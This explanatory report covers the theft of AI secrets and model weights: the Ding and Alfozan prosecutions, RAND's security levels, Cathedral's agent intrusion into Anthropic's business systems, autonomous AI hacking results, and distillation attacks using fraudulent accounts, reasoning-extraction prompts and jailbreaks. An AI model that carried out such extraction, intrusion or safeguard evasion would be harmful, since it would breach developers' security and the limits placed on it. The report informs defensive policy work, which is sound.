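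The reported size of the theft depends on what is counted. The indictment lists more than 1,000 files. Prosecutors later counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). At trial, they alleged that over 100 documents contained Google's proprietary technology (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*). The lowest figure probably covers only the documents prosecutors treated as trade secrets.

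Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about a post as chief technology officer. It paid 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. A Zhisuan document described experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

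Google noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. After Google found out that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive, staff searched his network history and, around 29 December, discovered that he had been uploading stolen files for a year.

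Google also checked its entrance cameras and found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December, at his request, so that he appeared to be in the office while he was in China. Google's security system compared badge records with login locations to catch such mismatches, and it automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. Both measures depended partly on knowing where an employee was. The company recovered his laptop on 4 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight.

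Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. His lawyer told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for three hours, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The espionage verdicts were overturned less than seven months after the jury returned them.

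### Theft for a company and theft for a state

Congress created both offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Each covers taking, copying or knowingly receiving a trade secret without permission. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. To show that Google had taken such steps, prosecutors described its guards, badges and employment contracts at length in the indictment.

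To convict someone of stealing trade secrets under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

Economic espionage under section 1831 carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", but the benefit need not be economic. An instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A state-owned steelmaker qualifies, but a private company does not qualify merely because it is Chinese.

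Prosecutors argued that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state as well as himself. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited national AI policy. Soon afterwards he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach international standards in computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from December proposed selling to government agencies and universities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he meant to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop chips.

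Every espionage count covered thefts between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but this evidence came from the following autumn and winter. At a hearing before his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from Ding's later plans what he had intended in April. Prosecutors replied that he might have had the plan from the start. They also argued that downloading the files to his own computer in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria thought that the theft was complete in April and that prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

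On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. At most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

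The ruling therefore depended partly on how prosecutors had framed the case. If they had presented the December download as a separate theft, the talent application would have come in the same month. They would still have had to show that selling services to a state body counts as benefiting it through the theft, which is arguable. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove the state connection through communications, payments or a documented relationship. Xu's case had all three because he was an intelligence officer.

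On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. The prison term is short even for theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the engineer Chenguang Gong received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, including files on technology for detecting missile launches.

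Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the sanctioned entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department acted under a 2023 law on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials can apply that law without a criminal trial, so the sanctions do not restore the finding that Chhabria rejected.

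### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. IANS reports that prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in toilet paper and leaving it behind the television in a room where executives met. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets, economic espionage, or acting for Saudi Arabia or any other state.

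To convict him on this charge, prosecutors must prove that he deliberately recorded conversations the speakers reasonably expected to be private, but not why he wanted the recordings or who would hear them. According to IANS, prosecutors say investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer and that what he meant to do with them "remains under investigation".

The Saudi connection has come up mainly in arguments over bail. EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026) reported that Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody on 19 October after prosecutors cited his Saudi contacts and the help his family had received with travel. Prosecutors have also alleged that he was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Ma. Such contacts may be relevant to whether a defendant will flee, but they are not evidence that anyone in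 Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings.

On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The bail decision does not clear him or prevent further charges. Prosecutors have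 asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was set for 3 December.

### Iran, Russia and recruitment for Chinese intelligence

In February 2026, prosecutors in California charged three engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, with stealing secrets about mobile processors and moving files to Iran. They accused one of them, Samaneh Ghandali, of photographing her husband's work computer screen the night before a trip to Iran. Her husband, another of the three defendants, worked at a different company. Photographing a screen leaves no record of a file transfer. The charges were theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage, so prosecutors did not have to prove any benefit to the Iranian state.

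Prosecutors have also charged a Russian with stalking Palantir employees, according to Constantin. Stalking is a separate offence from spying, and a conviction would not by itself show who wanted the employees watched.

A recent case about attempts to recruit US military personnel shows what evidence of state direction looks like. Liren Lai and Yuance Chen, two men linked to Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced each to 30 months. The Justice Department described a $10,000 cash drop in January 2022 and a further payment of about $20,000 that Lai was told to arrange in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026). Prosecutors have not publicly alleged comparable payments from an intelligence service in the Ding or Alfozan cases.

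### Applicants under false identities

Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more attempts, according to Constantin. Anthropic was describing past attempts, not just the possible dangers that companies list in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It did not name a country in the statement, and some of the applicants may have been ordinary fraudsters.

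North Korea has used false job applications more extensively than any other country in the public record. Its workers apply for remote jobs with stolen or invented identities. A helper in the United States receives the company laptop, keeps it running at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the worker appears to be in the United States. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran such a "laptop farm", to eight and a half years in prison. The workers she helped got jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

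The workers' main aim is usually to earn wages for the North Korean government, but they can also obtain secrets because they have an employee's access. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a scheme in which someone abroad had used a laptop from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. That person opened technical files covered by American arms-export rules. The FBI had warned in January that some of the workers were copying source code and threatening to publish it unless their employers paid.

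Background checks can miss a stolen identity, because the records belong to a real person with a clean history. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check. The new employee had used AI to alter a stock photograph. The company noticed only when the laptop it had sent out began loading malware, so an impostor who just did the job would have been harder to detect.

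### What the counts include and leave out

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted roughly 2,900 incidents at cleared firms and universities. The count covers much besides AI and may leave out attempts on a developer's commercial business. The share of suspicious-contact reports that analysts classed as incidents rose from about 8 per cent to about 13 per cent, which could reflect more foreign interest, better reports or a change in how analysts sort them.

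Prosecutions are another possible measure of theft, but their number depends heavily on how much effort the government puts into enforcement. The Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to stop foreign adversaries from acquiring sensitive American technology. By the end of 2024 it had charged 25 criminal cases, many of them about smuggled goods rather than dishonest employees. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited by the New York Times. A White House official responded that the administration had taken other enforcement and counterintelligence measures. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, new in November 2026, emphasizes guarding against the misuse of advanced AI rather than stopping employees from taking secrets abroad. A fall in trade-secret prosecutions after the change would therefore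 be weak evidence that theft had fallen.

The known cases probably overrepresent careless thieves. Ding stored Google's secrets on Google's own cloud service and presented his company at a public event while still employed at Google. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took 19 months from the first upload to discover the theft, although it had used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour by employees, as The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reported. A trained agent who memorised a training method instead of copying files might leave no evidence.

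Some detected cases also never become public, because a company may dismiss a suspect quietly to avoid publicity, and a counterintelligence success may never lead to a trial. The public record may understate what countries other than China do, because American investigators have concentrated on China.

Counting accusations or charges can also overstate spying, because some cases fail. In 2021 a federal judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee professor accused of hiding ties to a Chinese university, of every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). In 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial (Law360, *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*).

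The record is also out of date by the time it becomes public. In Ding's case, three years and eight months passed between the first upload and the jury's verdict. At that pace, the verdict on a theft that began in December 2026 would come in August 2030.

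## Theft of model weights by hacking

A hacker who copies a model's weights has a working product, whereas Linwei Ding's company in Shanghai would still have had to build one from the documents he took from Google. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which an expert may be able to infer from the weights.

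Weights are easier to guard than most other secrets. Many engineers have to know a model's architecture, and any of them could memorise it, but hardly anyone needs to read the whole weights file. A company can therefore keep the file behind software that sends questions to the model and returns its answers but offers no way to copy the weights.

### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send the file in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes a little over nine days.

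Defenders limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold model weights because the weights are large, so a strict limit makes them slow to steal. The limit need not stop researchers from using the model, since its answers are tiny by comparison. Even 10 megabits per second leaves room for roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text every second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic in this way.

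Nine days is enough time to stop the copying only if somebody notices it, and RAND warns that most intrusions by states and other persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 kilobits per second would stretch the copying to about two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. But a service with hundreds of millions of users needs far more capacity than that, and usually keeps copies of the weights in several data centres. Attackers can also shorten the transfer by compressing the file. A traffic limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive or passing on an algorithmic secret that can be told in a sentence.

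### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's study introduced the vocabulary that developers and officials now use. It defined five grades of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation, and a matching security level for each. RAND interviewed 32 people for the study, including 14 from frontier developers and six government security specialists.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
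|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

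The same intelligence service can appear in either of the last two rows. Even the most advanced states seldom mount the largest operations, so a company at SL4 might withstand a service's ordinary attempts for years and still lose its weights once stealing them became a national priority. RAND is also more cautious about the top level, saying only that a system there could "plausibly" stop one of these largest operations.

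The study groups 38 ways of getting at model weights into nine families. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, breaking the system that checks logins, and bypassing that system, for instance through a poorly protected second copy of the weights. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI software. The other four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical entry; tampering through suppliers; and recruiting or planting insiders. Good protection against one family does not protect a company against the others.

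The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about what leading states can do, including whether those states have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods feasible only for the two strongest grades of attacker. Its estimates assume a foreign service working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to operate against it at home.

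### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of developers' security staff, data-centre operators and government specialists, began work in March 2025. In a talk that May, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the group aimed to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the rules and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

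The draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. Only machines in "weight enclaves" inside this network may handle the most sensitive weights. Each enclave sits in a single building, runs only tested and digitally signed code, and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Staff must use encrypted drives to move anything over that limit. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, with no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

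Companies increasingly spread training across several data centres, which exchange huge amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the draft rules may make this infeasible. The draft also requires AI chips that can protect a model's data even after an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on that computer's main processor for this protection, and chip makers' security guarantees generally don't cover physical attacks. A developer that relies on these chips therefore cannot fully comply until chip makers change their designs.

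The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The task force notes that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

### What developers say they meet

Developers promise less than SL5 in their safety frameworks. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google does not claim to have reached these levels.

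Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said the standard should stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but excluded sophisticated state attackers and some insiders with access to the systems that process weights from its scope. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's scale but close to its SL3. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security as a model's rating rises from "High" to "Critical", but OpenAI does not equate either rating with a RAND level in it.

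Outsiders have little to check these statements against. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded, after interviews with current and former staff, that security at the leading developers could not withstand an attack by a determined state. Its evidence was mostly anonymous, and the companies have since spent heavily on protection. No independent assessor is publicly known to have certified a frontier developer at SL4 or SL5. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that cover cybersecurity, but Lohn calls their security requirements abstract. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, points out that most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. A foreign service therefore has little reason to steal them.

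### What intruders are known to have taken

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Lohn's April testimony on how China acquires AI technology described no such case. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about. The developer would also see no obvious sign of the theft if the thief ran the model privately.

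The known leaks of weights came from people who had permission to have them. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither company could recall the file once others had downloaded it.

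Three security incidents at AI companies exposed other material, but none is known to have exposed model weights. An intruder got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to the New York Times. OpenAI did not tell the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual without links to a foreign government. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a hacker had taken the names and email addresses of some business users from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging mistake.

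### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the start-up. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat service, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting.

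Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the agents had seen some business contacts and basic account records, but no source code, weights or conversations with Claude. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

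The companies disagree about what the test proved. Cathedral wrote in a draft report that ordinary business software could endanger the most advanced organisations, and that defences had fallen badly behind new methods of attack. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken the programme's rules and not fully disclosed what it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and thought the problem was serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but added that every company struggles with this.

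The published facts about Cathedral do not show that a hacker could reach Claude's weights. The Slack messages are more worrying because some were about advanced models. A foreign service looking for algorithmic secrets might have found something useful in them without access to the machines that hold the weights.

### AI as attacker and defender

Cathedral's use of AI agents is part of a rapid change in what hacking requires. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) says the institute designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre over five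 months. Specialists had reviewed the network's security, and unlike many such tests, it had no deliberately planted way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). As recently as April, no model had completed even the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Anthropic's Mythos was the first to complete it, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

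The conditions favoured the attacker because no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. A spy using an ordinary account would face those safeguards, but one who had stolen the weights could remove them. The test also lacked the outgoing traffic limits and isolated enclaves that the SL5 draft prescribes, so the success rate is a poor guide to the chance of stealing a well-guarded model.

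The low cost matters more for RAND's scale, because the $10,000 that RAND allows an SL2 attacker would pay for about 59 attempts at $168 each. RAND graded attackers partly by how many experts they could assemble, and a model that supplies the expertise lets a small group attempt attacks that previously required a large one. A developer's SL3 defences may therefore face more capable attackers than RAND's interviewees had in mind in 2024.

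Results were more mixed when the security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a success rate of 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category, "Elite". Breaking into a frontier developer's best-protected systems may require work of that difficulty.

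AI models' hacking abilities have improved faster than forecast. In February 2026 the British institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience after the December results.

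Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems first. In June an American official said that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to its cybersecurity models so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Lohn notes that most major intrusions have exploited simple lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data, which an AI system could look for across a whole network.

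Finding a flaw is often quicker than getting the repair installed. Some machines cannot easily restart, and a faulty update can crash them. Once a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the original flaw and then attack customers who have not yet installed it. AI lets them do this faster. Some volunteers who maintain widely used software have stopped paying for reports of flaws because they receive more than they can handle. Lohn thought in April that it was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. A frontier developer is better placed than most companies because it has the strongest models and the staff to act on what they find, but it still has to wait for its suppliers, as Anthropic did after Cathedral's test.

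### Whether a company can hold out alone

Several specialists argue that no company can keep out a top intelligence service alone. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach RAND's highest security level.

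The argument is convincing for the operations in RAND's last row. A company cannot investigate job applicants as a government can, and it does not know which of its suppliers a foreign service has already penetrated. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They also point out that only governments and their contractors can get the strongest certified encryption devices. The NSA's voluntary partnerships with AI companies could provide some of what the companies lack.

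Government help would not guarantee security either. American intelligence agencies lost some of their own hacking tools to leaks and thefts made public in 2016 and 2017, despite security clearances and isolated networks. Some security practitioners doubt that even SL5 would stop a state that made stealing one company's weights a top priority. SL5 would make the theft slower and more expensive, and give defenders more chances to notice it.

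A developer has to weigh that gain against years of construction and slower research while its competitors carry on as before. The trade-off depends heavily on which models it isolates. A model that the public uses over the internet cannot run on a network with no outside connection, and years of extra protection are of little use if a rival will match the model within months. The SL5 draft is mainly meant for models that a company keeps to itself to automate AI research. Isolating those models would not interrupt any customer's service, and a rival state would gain the most from stealing them.

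Much of the protection below SL5 needs no government help. Companies can reduce the number of copies of their weights, limit outgoing traffic, require two people to approve access and check their suppliers' software. Competition gives companies a reason to delay even these steps, because they bear the cost while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Lohn therefore favours binding federal rules for developers large enough to afford them, such as those with at least $500 million in revenue. He suggests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might issue directives if Congress will not pass a law, as transport security officials have done for pipelines and railways. He also wants Congress to demand proof that developers can protect their technology before helping them with energy, finance or permits for data centres.

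## Open models and copying through queries

A foreign intelligence service can download an open-weight model as lawfully as anyone else, so it doesn't have to hack the company that made it. American export rules generally exempt published technology, so the download usually needs no licence. Research papers are also openly available. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published an account of how it had trained the model, so competitors everywhere could try the method.

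One well-documented case of military interest in open models involves Llama, made by the American company Meta. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on a system called ChatBIT. They had further trained an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, so that it could process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters reported the paper that November. Meta replied that its rules prohibited military use, but the company could not take the model back. ChatBIT is not publicly known to have entered service.

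The Chinese army now has strong domestic models to choose from. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, of dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington policy institute FDD, describes one use in military healthcare. American agencies can download the same models, and in September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

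Uren (2026) points out in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that users can quickly strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. He thinks this will eventually worry Beijing too, and cites reports that the government is considering export controls on Chinese open-weight models.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It needs only those answers, so it also works on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

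The competitor picks an ability, such as repairing faulty code, and writes thousands or millions of prompts that call for it. A program sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. The competitor discards bad answers, such as code that does not run, and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. If this works, the student can also handle similar problems that were not in the training data.

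AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the results of one expensive query.

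A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student tries many answers to a problem, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that score well. DeepSeek used Claude to supply the scores, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Google researchers devised the original form of the method in 2015. It uses much more than the teacher's answer. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of one), it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The student learns to match all these probabilities by reducing a quantity called the loss:

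L = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the student's. The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. T is the "temperature", which divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. The factor T² keeps the adjustments to the student about the same size when T changes. Developers average this loss over every position in a text and often add a second term that rewards the known correct answer.

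A customer of a closed model generally sees only text, or at best the probabilities of a few tokens. The student then has to learn from a simpler loss, −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60 per cent, another 30 and a third 10. The full method passes on all three numbers, but a text answer contains just one of the words. Estimating the 30 per cent figure to within about three points would take roughly 230 repeated samples. Copying from text is therefore a weaker form of distillation, although very many answers can partly make up for it. Anyone with an open-weight teacher can calculate the full probabilities.

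Querying a model copies some of its capabilities much better than others. In early 2025 a team from Stanford University and other institutions trained a Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 at competition mathematics. The Qwen model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the examples taught it to reason at length.

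Broad knowledge is harder to copy. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies about as good as ChatGPT, but closer testing showed that they had picked up its style and improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. Safeguards may not carry over either, because a model trained on answers that include no refusals of dangerous requests has none to imitate. The original model's answers also reveal little about how it was developed. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

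### The accusations of 2026

Google and OpenAI both made accusations of model copying on 12 February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. Google normally shows users only a summary of a model's internal reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to write that reasoning in the user's language, apparently to obtain the full version for training another model in languages other than English. Google said its systems caught the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not attribute the campaign to a named company or to China.

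In a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had disguised their traffic by sending it through other companies' routing services. Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, quotes the memo as describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

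On 23 February Anthropic published the most detailed figures. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
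| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, using software tools |

Anthropic said the companies had bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced the kind of training data that developers try to hide. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

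The US government repeated the charge on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios sent his memo to the heads of federal agencies. According to Axios, he wrote that the accused used proxy accounts to avoid detection and used "jailbreaks", or prompts that get around a model's restrictions. In July he accused Moonshot by name of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation.

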